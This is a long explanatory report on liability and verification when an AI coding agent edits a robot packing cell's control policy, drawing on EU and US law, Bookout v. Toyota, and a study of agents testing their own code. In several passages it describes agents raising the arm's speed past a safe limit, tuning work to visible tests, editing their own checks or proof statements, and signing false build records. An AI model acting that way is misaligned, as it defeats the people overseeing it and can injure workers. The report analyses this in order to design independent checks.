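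The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers publish a grasping program and the integrator builds it into a cell for sale, the integrator, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the program. Software can be free of charge and still fall outside the exemption. Under Recital 14, software supplied in return for personal data is commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky doubts that the exemption would cover a free tool on a company's website.

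A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 measures this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. This defence would fail in the packing cell case because ISO published the formula for the separation distance in 2016.

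The maker of a neural network has a better argument if no available test could have revealed one dangerous response among millions of inputs. But engineers already know that networks can respond unpredictably, so the worker could argue more convincingly that the discoverable defect was letting a network move an arm near people without an independent safeguard. A manufacturer that keeps control of the software must also keep up with new knowledge.

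Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. In Finland, a manufacturer would therefore be liable even for a defect in a robot's policy that could not have been discovered.

### Whether the agent's supplier made a component or a tool

If the integrator had hired a software company to write the control policy, that company would be the manufacturer of a component. It would be liable under Article 8 if its defective component made the cell defective. It is debatable whether a company that supplies a coding agent is in the same position.

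The agent's supplier is arguably the manufacturer of the policy, as a component of the cell. A component can be intangible, and the policy is part of the cell whether a programmer or an agent wrote it. The supplier built the system that produced the code, charged for its use, and understands the agent's weaknesses far better than the plant does. The aim stated in Recital 36 is to let injured people claim against any manufacturer involved in production. It would be strange if a software company could avoid liability by replacing its programmers with an agent and selling access to that agent.

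The supplier can argue that it sold only a tool, just as a company that makes welding machines doesn't manufacture the car frames its customers weld. The supplier may never learn that the packing cell exists, while the plant chooses the task, supplies the files and decides whether to run the result. The definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who "has a product designed", which describes a plant that instructs an agent. The supplier could add that it delivered source code, which Recital 13 treats as information and not as a product. The source-code argument is weak if the agent also installed the code and ran it on the arm.

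The tool reading is more convincing for a frozen policy, because the finished cell works without the agent and the supplier controls neither the task nor the release. It is much less convincing for a system like ACAP, whose agents write programs while the robot works. A digital service counts as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, and such a robot can't do its task without the agents. The agent that rewrites the packing policy every night is an intermediate case. The arm can pack boxes without the agent, but the agent may still be an "inter-connected" item, which the definition of a component also covers.

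Even a supplier of tools can be liable, because the agent is itself software and therefore a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people. If the supplier is outside the EU, its EU importer or authorised representative can also be liable.

The worker has to prove a different defect under each reading. If the supplier made the policy, she can point to the policy that ran the arm too fast. If it supplied only a tool, she has to show that the agent itself was less safe than people are entitled to expect. This would be difficult if the plant asked for more boxes per hour and never mentioned the scanner. She would have a stronger case if the plant had told the agent never to exceed 0.5 metres per second and the agent exceeded that limit anyway.

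The supplier might also avoid liability if it is treated as a component manufacturer. Article 11 exempts a component manufacturer that proves the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. In the packing cell, the danger came from the integrator's design, in which the scanner setting depended on a speed that nothing enforced.

Under either reading, Article 15 prevents the supplier from using its terms of service against the worker. The plant has no such protection. If it compensates her and then tries to recover the money from the supplier, national law applies, and a disclaimer the plant accepted when it signed up for the agent may leave it paying the full amount.

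## Bookout v. Toyota and US liability for control software

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. Liability for injuries is mostly a matter of state law, and an injured person has to prove the cause without the EU's presumptions of defect. In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* blamed a car's throttle software for a death, although nobody could show which fault had occurred.

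### The crash and the source code

In 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control and hit an embankment. The crash severely injured the driver, 76-year-old Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013). The car's software read the accelerator pedal and set the throttle, the valve that controls engine power by letting in air. There was no mechanical link between the pedal and the throttle.

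Lawyers suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside machines, whose team studied the source code for about 18 months. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr's trial slides, describes 24 tasks running at once on the main processor. One of them, called Task X in court, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran all five of the system's fail-safe modes. If a fault in memory flipped a single bit, Task X would stop, and the fail-safes would stop with it. Another task would keep holding the throttle at its last setting. In a road test that reproduced this fault, the car accelerated from a cruise-control setting of 68 miles per hour to more than 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

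Two other protections could have caught the failure. A watchdog timer restarts a computer when its software stops checking in, but Toyota's could not detect the death of most tasks. A second processor monitored the first, but it detected Task X's death only when the driver's use of the brake changed. If the driver was already pressing the brake when the task died, even lightly, the monitor acted only after the driver released the pedal completely.

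Barr proposed a simple alternative in which the monitor restarts the main computer if the driver is braking and the throttle isn't closing. The chip already had the memory and the signals for this, so the change would have cost nothing per car.

The slides also report problems with Toyota's software development, including more than 80,000 violations of the MISRA C rules and the lack of a system for tracking bugs. A Toyota witness testified that the company never received the monitor chip's source code from its supplier and didn't review that software's design.

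### Inferring a cause that left no trace

The plaintiffs could not produce a record of the failure. Restarting the car cleared the fault, and the software kept no log of such errors. The Camry's crash recorder stored nothing from before an impact. Barr conceded that nobody could identify the specific defect with certainty, and instead asked the jury to reason by elimination:

1. The throttle was open while the driver braked, because the car should otherwise have stopped in a shorter distance.
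2. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and inspections found no mechanical fault.
3. The death of Task X could hold the throttle open without leaving a trace.
4. It was therefore more likely than not that Task X had died.

The first step depended largely on physical evidence. Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, mentions 150 feet of skid marks in slides from a later talk (Koopman, 2014). Toyota had blamed many such incidents on drivers pressing the accelerator by mistake, but a lawyer for the plaintiffs told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that the company couldn't explain the marks away.

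The third step is weaker. Barr showed that Task X could die, but not how often it died on the road. The theory also required the driver's foot to be on the brake already when the task died and to stay at least partly on it afterwards, because the monitor would have cut the engine's power if the driver had fully released the pedal. Barr answered that many people who pump the brakes don't fully release the pedal. That is plausible, but it adds another condition to an already rare event. The evidence that the defect caused this crash was much more open to dispute than the strong evidence that the design was defective.

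### NASA's study and the verdict

The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had already asked NASA to look for electronic causes of sudden acceleration. NASA engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) found no evidence that electronics were a likely cause of large throttle openings. Complaints had risen with publicity, but had not consistently risen when electronic throttles were introduced.

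They did name an undetected malfunction of the main processor as one of two theoretical causes, and wrote that a lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less careful, saying in a release on the U.S. Department of Transportation website (2019) that there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed acceleration in Toyotas.

Owners reported sudden acceleration about once every 1.4 billion miles. Even if software had caused every case, testers would have had to drive about 4.2 billion miles for a 95% chance of seeing one. NASA therefore relied heavily on analysing the design. According to Barr, some of what NASA had been told was wrong, including that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits. NASA also did not evaluate Toyota's processes for managing hazards, which became a large part of the trial.

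In *Bookout v. Toyota Motor Corporation*, a jury in the District Court of Oklahoma County awarded $3 million in compensation. At least nine of the twelve jurors agreed, the minimum Oklahoma requires. The verdict form records that, on Bookout's own claims, they found Toyota liable for a defective product but rejected a claim of deceit. They also found that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights, which allowed them to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled confidentially within hours, before the jury could set an amount. State law would have limited punitive damages to another $3 million.

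Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict. Because Toyota settled, no appeals court reviewed the reasoning, and the verdict doesn't bind other courts. Toyota had won three earlier jury trials over sudden acceleration, though none had included this evidence about the software.

### Four routes to liability

Someone hurt by a robot can sue under several legal theories at once. In a negligence claim, they must prove that the defendant had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. California's version of this rule makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a 2025 bill.

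Judges sometimes say that reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose having the packing cell's safety controller enforce the speed limit would have cost $5,000, and leaving the limit out created a foreseeable 10% chance of a $200,000 injury over the cell's lifetime. The expected loss was $20,000, so leaving the limit out would be negligent.

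In a defective design claim, the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, which helps when an agent wrote the code. Many states apply a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks at an acceptable cost. The balancing of risk and cost is much like that in negligence, but the test applies to the product instead of its makers' conduct. Other states, including Oklahoma, ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

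Strict liability of this kind generally applies only to companies that supply products commercially. It covers the integrator, but normally not a plant whose agent writes a policy for the plant's own use. The EU directive, by contrast, also covers some companies that make products for themselves.

Failure to warn is a separate claim, and it requires that the missing warning caused the injury. If the packing cell's handbook omitted the speed the scanner depended on, the integrator might still avoid liability on this claim by showing that the supervisor never opened the handbook, so a better warning in it would not have prevented the injury.

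Professional malpractice law holds people to the standards of their profession. It could apply to an engineer who sealed the cell's design without having responsible charge. US courts have generally refused to recognise malpractice by programmers, who need no licence, so a malpractice claim is of little use against most people who write robot software or supervise an agent that does.

### When software counts as a product

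The plaintiffs in *Bookout* were suing over a car, so nobody had to argue that software is a product. The same applies to a suit over a packing cell sold with its control policy installed. Whether software is a product matters for companies that supply only software, such as a coding agent's developer.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a widely used summary of US law, defines a product as tangible personal property and includes other items that people distribute and use in a similar enough way. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas and words as products, so that publishers aren't strictly liable for what readers do. Software can contain words and ideas, but it can also operate a machine.

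In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son took his own life following months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas expressed in it. The order relied partly on an earlier Florida ruling that someone hit by a Lyft driver could treat the Lyft app as a product, because the claim was that the app's design had distracted the driver.

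By this reasoning, a control policy should usually count as a product, because when a robot arm hits someone, the injury comes from what the software made the arm do, not from an idea or message.

The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if its component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration caused the defect. The mother alleged that Google had contributed technology and provided computing services tailored to the chatbot company. The company's use of similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough.

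Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this reasoning could extend to any developer that offers a language model for others to integrate. That may go too far for a company that only sells access to a standard coding agent. The company would be more exposed to liability if its engineers had helped connect the agent to the packing cell.

The order is weak authority, however, because the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties later settled. Still, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places it in a broader trend of courts extending their reasoning about social media platforms to standalone AI systems. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) also describes a growing number of lawsuits over injuries allegedly caused by AI, in which courts must apply terms such as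 "product" and "defect" to new facts.

### California's AB 316 and the federal AI LEAD Act

In California, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend itself against these claims by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, comes from AB 316 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The state assembly approved the bill's final version 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*).

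The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". An injured person must still prove negligence or a defect, so the ban doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame other people or companies, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

If someone sued over the packing cell in California, AB 316 would stop the integrator from blaming the agent for raising the speed. The integrator could still blame the plant for letting the agent edit the speed and for merging the change. In most states it could also argue that the plant had substantially altered the cell after the sale. The worker would reply that the integrator should have foreseen such an edit. AB 316 leaves these arguments to the ordinary liability rules, so its main effect is to keep the dispute between people and companies.

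The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would create federal liability rules for AI systems. The bill would settle the dispute over definitions by treating AI systems as products, and would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a company that deploys a system would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

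The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue within four years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. It would also cover harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterwards. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in the Judiciary Committee. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it within weeks.

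### Workers' compensation

If the packing cell were in the United States, the injured worker usually couldn't sue the plant, even though its supervisor merged the change. Under workers' compensation, an employer or its insurer pays for medical care and part of the lost wages regardless of fault. In return, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer for negligence. Most states make an exception if the employer intended the injury, and some make one if it knew an injury was practically certain, but merging the change carelessly would meet neither condition.

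Workers' compensation doesn't pay for pain and suffering, so a badly injured worker has a strong reason to sue someone other than the employer. The integrator is the obvious defendant, followed by the robot maker and the agent's supplier. The company that made the dangerous change may therefore be missing from the trial while the others argue over its share of the blame.

States differ on how much the integrator owes when the plant is also at fault. Suppose the worker's losses come to $1 million, and a jury finds the plant 70% responsible and the integrator 30%. The integrator owes $300,000 in a state where it pays only its own share, and $1 million in a state that holds it liable for the whole loss. Either way, the compensation insurer can usually recover some or all of its payments from the worker's award.

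The worker would have even fewer options if the plant had built the cell itself and had its own agent write the policy. There would be no integrator to sue, and the makers of the arm and scanner could show that their components worked. She might have only workers' compensation. A visitor or an outside contractor's employee hurt by the same arm could generally sue the plant for negligence, and in California the plant couldn't defend itself by arguing that its AI agent had acted autonomously.

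### What an expert would examine

Barr's team could examine human decisions as well as code. An expert in the packing cell case would need substitutes for some of that evidence.

| Evidence in *Bookout* | Counterpart for an agent-written policy |
|---|---|
| Source code of the throttle system | The exact code or network weights running at the time |
| Testimony from Toyota about its design process | The agent's instructions and logs, and testimony from the people who gave it access |
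| Toyota's coding rules and its breaches of them | The checks the agent had to pass, and whether it could change them |
| Road tests with Task X disabled | Measurements of the arm's stopping distance at both speeds |
| A restart by the monitor chip as a safer alternative | A speed limit enforced by the safety controller |

The packing cell case would be easier to prove than the Camry case, because the expert can repeat the failure and the jury doesn't have to infer the cause by elimination. The expert also doesn't need to know why the agent chose 1.0 metres per second. As with Toyota's monitor chip, the strongest argument is that people could have added a safeguard cheaply.

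Some of Barr's other evidence would count for less. Thousands of broken coding rules suggest that a company's engineers lacked discipline, but the agent's change to the packing cell broke none. An expert would learn more by asking who decided what the agent could edit, which tests it had to pass, and whether anyone compared the result with the risk assessment.

The expert could also give the same agent the same task many times. If the agent raised the speed past the safe limit in 18 of 20 runs, the integrator or the plant would struggle to argue that the edit was unforeseeable. This experiment requires the same version of the model, which its supplier may have withdrawn by the time of the trial.

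If a robot controlled by a neural network suddenly swung a box at a worker, the case would be much closer to *Bookout*. Without a record of the sensor readings, nobody could rerun the network on the same input. The worker's lawyers would have to rule out other causes, as Barr did, and hope to find evidence as persuasive as the skid marks.

The plant's records matter even if the worker can't sue the plant, because she can subpoena them. A company that destroys records once it expects a lawsuit risks a penalty, and a judge may let the jury assume the records would have hurt the company's case. In federal court, a judge can allow that assumption about electronic records only with proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. A plant that deleted its agent's logs every morning, before anyone was hurt, would usually avoid the penalty.

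### Whether following a standard protects the defendant

Compliance with a standard helps a defendant but rarely decides the case. Juries may treat compliance as evidence that a design was reasonable and still decide the whole industry should have done better. Some states presume a product isn't defective if it meets certain government regulations, but ISO 10218 is a voluntary industry standard, so that presumption usually wouldn't apply. An integrator can't rely on the scanner's certificate either, because the scanner worked and the danger came from the arm's speed.

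In *Bookout*, standards mainly helped the plaintiffs. Barr used Toyota's own coding rules and the industry's to argue that the company had been careless, and NASA's largely favourable study did not prevent the verdict. But breaching a standard doesn't prove causation, and Barr didn't show that any particular violation among the 80,000 had caused the crash.

The packing cell's integrator would have a respectable defence if it had followed ISO 10218 closely, listing the speed limit as a safety function and having the safety controller enforce it. In that case, though, the worker would probably not have been hurt. If the integrator left the limit in an editable file, the worker's expert could use the same standard to show what a competent integrator should have done.

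## An experiment on checking software that an agent wrote and tested

Anyone judging an agent-written policy, whether a supervisor before release or an expert witness after an injury, needs to know who wrote the tests it passed. Often the agent did, as with ENPIRE's success check. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (October 2026), Sion and April, of the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, measured how many faults an agent's own tests miss and whether a separate AI verifier finds more. Their study used ordinary software with no robot.

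An agent that certifies its own work can mislead people in several ways. It may tune the program to the tests it can see. It may misread the specification and write code and tests that contain the same mistake. Or it may write correct code but test only the behaviour it thought of, so a later edit can break other behaviour without failing a test.

### Four gaps between what people want and what the software does

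Sion and April distinguish four places where a program can go wrong even if it passes its tests. The examples here apply them to the packing cell.

| Gap | What may not match | Example | What can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people want and the written specification | The specification asks for more boxes per hour and doesn't mention people | A person's judgement |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The specification limits the arm to 0.5 m/s, but the program allows 1.0 | Checking the program against the specification |
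| Evaluation | The specification and the tests the agent can see | No visible test puts a person in the cell | Keeping other tests hidden from the agent |
| Model | The assumed conditions and the real ones | The specification assumes light boxes, but the plant packs heavy ones | Experience in operation |

In the paper's notation, *P* ⊨ *S* means that the program satisfies the specification, and *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R* means that the specification, together with assumptions about the world, guarantees what people require. Checking a program can establish only that *P* ⊨ *S*. If the specification leaves something out or the assumptions are false, a program can satisfy *S* and still hurt someone. The packing cell originally had this kind of fault because nobody had specified that the arm must stay at 0.5 metres per second.

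Sion and April therefore want a person to approve, before any code exists, a list of what must be demonstrated and what evidence will count. A verifier that has not seen the builder's conversation then gathers the evidence. It gives the builder examples of failures but not the tests, and it does not fix the code. A person decides whether to release the program. IEC 61508 similarly calls for assessors who had no part in the work.

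The list grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code, so a person could still read it if an agent rewrote the policy every night. However, the experiment tested only part of this scheme, because the verifiers worked directly from specifications and release decisions followed a fixed rule.

### Three services and 46 planted faults

The researchers used three small Python services. They wrote one that handled documents and payments. Two AI models that took no other part in the experiment, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote the other two, a room-booking service and an equipment-loan service. Each service had a specification with ten requirements, a correct reference program, a few visible tests and a larger hidden set. The three services had 46 planted faults in total. Each was one small edit to the reference program that the visible tests missed and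 the hidden tests caught.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, and could revise both for up to five rounds. A fresh session of the same model then acted as verifier. It first wrote tests from the specification without seeing the program, and the researchers froze those tests. It then read the program and added more. At this stage the researchers also showed it up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch. In another condition, the verifier was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

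The researchers ran everything five times for each service, which gave 15 runs, and counted how many planted faults each set of tests detected.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Fresh session, from the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh session, with the program in view | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
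| Fresh session, both steps | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both steps | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The fresh two-step verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, and one less often. The two tied on the remaining 34. If the two sets of tests were equally good, a split this lopsided among the other 12 would occur only about 0.6% of the time. There was no difference between them on the equipment-loan service.

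The builder and the fresh verifier differed on faults in details that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. In the payment service, for example, each request carries a key so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice, and the specification ties this key to the user. The builder got this right in every run. But its tests never caught the planted faults that tied the key, or a reader's place in a list of documents, to a single login session instead. The fresh verifier caught them in six of ten opportunities. Such gaps in the tests are dangerous when an agent rewrites a policy every night, because the existing tests have to catch mistakes in later versions.

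The fresh context may not explain all of the improvement over the builder. The two-step verifier used about 126,000 additional tokens per run and saw examples of what its tests had missed, while the builder got neither. The session that worked only from the specification, without seeing the program, also did better than the builder, but it too used extra tokens. A fairer comparison would give the builder the same number of extra tokens to improve its own tests.

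Writing tests from the specification also exposed ambiguities. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty retry key is valid. Fresh sessions that started from the specification asked about the empty key in eight of ten runs, while the builder never raised it. Such questions can help people narrow the requirement gap. But no verifier asked whether an administrator should be able to read everyone's documents, so people can't assume that an agent will notice every missing rule.

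### Whether the verifier should come from another provider

GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder's own tests, and it did not detect any of the 46 faults more often than the fresh Claude session did. Plants might still gain from using another provider, because the experiment compared only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this job. It also used just over half as many tokens as the fresh Claude session.

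The usual reason for choosing a different model is that two sessions of the same model may misread a specification in the same way. Sion and April cite an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail together. But in their own experiment the builder didn't misread the specification, so there was no shared misunderstanding for a verifier to find. The results support using a fresh session to find missing tests, but the experiment didn't test whether a fresh session would catch a misreading that comes from the model itself.

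### A release gate that blocked correct programs

The release rule released a program only if it passed every visible test and every test in the evidence. All 15 of the builder's programs also passed the hidden tests, so the rule should have released them all. When the rule was first run, with the fresh verifier's tests from both steps, it blocked 14 of them.

Most of the blocks came from a defect in the researchers' harness, the software that ran the tests. It ran some tests without the input values they needed, so they crashed even on the correct reference program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had looked invalid. In one run, the builder diagnosed the problem, replying that the verifier's functions had been "called without their arguments", and left its program unchanged.

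With the harness corrected, the rule still blocked eight correct programs. When the researchers counted only tests that the reference program passed, the rule blocked two. The tests that blocked those two required the service to accept passwords made of characters that a computer can't encode, which the specification didn't ask for.

If a gate rejected 14 of 15 good changes, a supervisor under pressure to keep boxes moving would soon override it. The builder's own tests blocked nothing, so anyone who judged by convenience would prefer them. Sion and April recommend showing the person in charge which tests the builder disputes and why, instead of just telling that person to block the change.

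This experiment doesn't show how often the gate would have stopped a bad program from the builder, because the builder never produced one. The faults planted to stand in for an agent's real mistakes were small edits to a correct program. Other researchers have found that, on larger tasks, agents pass all the visible tests and then fail hidden ones. The services here may have been too simple, or their specifications too precise, for that to happen.

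### Shared mistakes in a robot's simulator

Independent tests are harder to get for a robot because they need somewhere to run. Suppose one agent builds a simulator of the packing cell, trains a policy in it and writes the success check. The agent assumes that the arm always brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, but the real arm manages only 1.5 when it carries two boxes. With that load, the simulated arm stops from 1.0 metre per second in 20 centimetres, and the real one takes 33. The policy learns to rely on the shorter distance and still passes the success check.

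A verifier that had never seen the policy might test the arm with two boxes. But if it ran that test in the same simulator, the policy would pass again, because even an independent test would rely on the agent's mistake about braking. To catch that mistake, somebody would have to measure the real arm, or at least build the simulator from measurements that the agent hadn't supplied.

Physical tests are also slow. In the software experiment, the researchers had 25 sets of tests for each service, so checking every set against every fault meant running 1,150 combinations. If each took ten minutes on a robot, the comparison would take eight days. When the researchers corrected a defect in their harness, they could rescore the same tests without calling a model again. On a robot, a similar defect could mean repeating the trials.

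A small Python service usually gives the same answer to the same request, but a robot may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A team needs about 430 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. At a minute per trial, all the trials would take more than 14 hours of robot time.

A plant could still use much of the method. Someone other than the agent could write tests from the safety requirements before the policy exists, and keep them hidden from the agent. The plant could insert known faults in the simulated cell, such as a doubled speed or a drop-off point moved towards the opening, and see whether the tests catch them. It could then reserve time on the real robot for checking the simulator's most important assumptions, starting with how quickly the arm stops.

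### Proofs that a computer can check

For some properties, a plant could ask for a machine-checked proof instead of trusting the author of the tests. People or agents write an exact statement about the program, such as "the commanded speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second". An agent then writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Unlike a test, which covers one input at a time, a proof can cover every input the statement allows.

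The proof's author doesn't have to be trustworthy. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. This gives a proof a great advantage over a review record, which an agent can invent.

Until recently, such proofs took so much work that they were limited to a few important programs. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

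The team started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. They turned these tests into statements that a compiled program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 entry points into the libraries and took a few weeks.

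The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is too much text for people to review, but a proof checker can check it for them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Anthropic sells Claude and so benefits from the result, but it has published some of the proofs and invited others to check them.

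These proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. OpenNET notes that they don't cover problems with multiple threads, dynamically linked libraries or hardware faults. That would exclude much of what went wrong in *Bookout*, where 24 tasks ran at once and the plaintiffs blamed a flipped bit in memory. A robot's controller also typically runs several tasks at once, so proving that it works correctly would require a more complicated model.

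### Whether the specification is right

A program can avoid crashing and still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that automated tools rarely detect when software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. Doubling the packing arm's speed from 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second is an error of this kind, and a proof that the policy never crashes would be valid at either speed.

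Readers can also take "verified" to mean much more than the proof establishes. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The verifier had confirmed, for example, that a program would finish, but usually not that its answer would be right. The earlier system's prompt hadn't asked for statements of the expected result, so the main fault is reporting the 99.1% as if it measured correctness.

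Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires every program to refer to a specification. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one likely reason. In the paper's example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any number that isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

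Even with a good specification, the proof depends on the software beneath it. In the blog post *log who watches the watchers*, the author fuzzed a version of the compression program zlib that ten agents had built and proved. The proved code had no memory errors in 105 million executions, but there was a denial-of-service bug that no specification had covered, and a memory error in the supporting software, which the proofs had assumed was correct.

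Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, assumptions and model. They work for a company that sells verification, but the examples support their claim. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that Google DeepMind's agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about the messaging software Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people still have to judge and trust. That is only 0.4% as much text, but it is still a lot to read carefully. The system accepts a proof only if it matches the approved specification, so the agents can't make their task easier by proving something else.

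The packing plant would need the same rule. If the supervisor's system had accepted a new policy only with a proof that the commanded speed stays at or below 0.5 metres per second, it would have rejected the agent's change automatically. But if the agent could edit the limit in the statement being proved as well as in the code, it could prove the new version just as easily. Approval would therefore apply to the statement, and any change to the statement would require new approval. This could also work for a neural network if a few lines of ordinary code capped the speed it requested and the proof showed that no command could bypass that code.

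### Whether the model of the world is right

A robot can fail to do its job even when its software provably meets its specification. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generate supervisors, which are programs that choose a robot's next action after the robot reports success or failure. The specification lists assumptions about the environment and what the supervisor must guarantee if they hold. Some supervisors met their specifications but could enter loops from which the robot would never reach its goal. A supervisor can sometimes satisfy its specification by preventing the environment from meeting an assumption, because some of its guarantees then no longer apply. The researchers added an automatic check for loops and dead ends that a supervisor must pass before it can run, and they flew a small drone using supervisors that had passed.

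A proof about the packing policy's commands also doesn't establish how the arm moves. To prove that the arm stops before it reaches someone, an agent would need a model of how the arm brakes. If the arm later carries two boxes and brakes more weakly, it needs more room to stop than the model allows, but the proof checker will still accept the old proof. Someone has to measure the real arm again to find the mistake.

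## Signed records for a robot policy: what an attestation would have to say

A test result or a proof applies to one version of a control policy and one set of assumptions about the machine. Whoever approves the policy needs to tie the evidence to both, so that nobody can later swap the file or lose track of the assumptions. Software companies do this with attestations, which are signed, checkable statements about how someone made, tested or approved a piece of software. Companies adopted them mainly to stop attackers from tampering with programs, so the existing formats include little that is specific to robots.

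### How a signed build record works

The record starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however large the file is. If the packing agent changes 0.5 to 1.0 in the control policy, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. Nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The open-source project in-toto provides a format for attaching claims to a file's hash. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement contains the file's name and hash, the type of claim, and the claim itself. One statement might describe how a server built the program, and another how the program performed in a test.

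A signature then shows who made the statement. With Sigstore, people can sign using an ordinary login instead of guarding a secret key for years. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the software creates a temporary key, obtains a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the login, signs the file, and stores the signature and certificate in a permanent log. Anyone who has the file can check it against the log.

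SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software from tampering. Its *Build* requirements have three levels, based on how hard the build record is to forge.

| Level | What the software's maker does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides a record of who built the software, how, and from what | Honest mistakes, though the record is easy to forge |
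| 2 | Uses a hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Uses a service that keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Level 3 is especially important with a coding agent because the agent may write the build steps. If those steps could access the signing key, the agent could sign a false record.

In the packing cell, the program that loads a new policy onto the arm would also have to check the signature and reject any file without a valid record. The agent must not be able to edit that program.

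### What a signature proves

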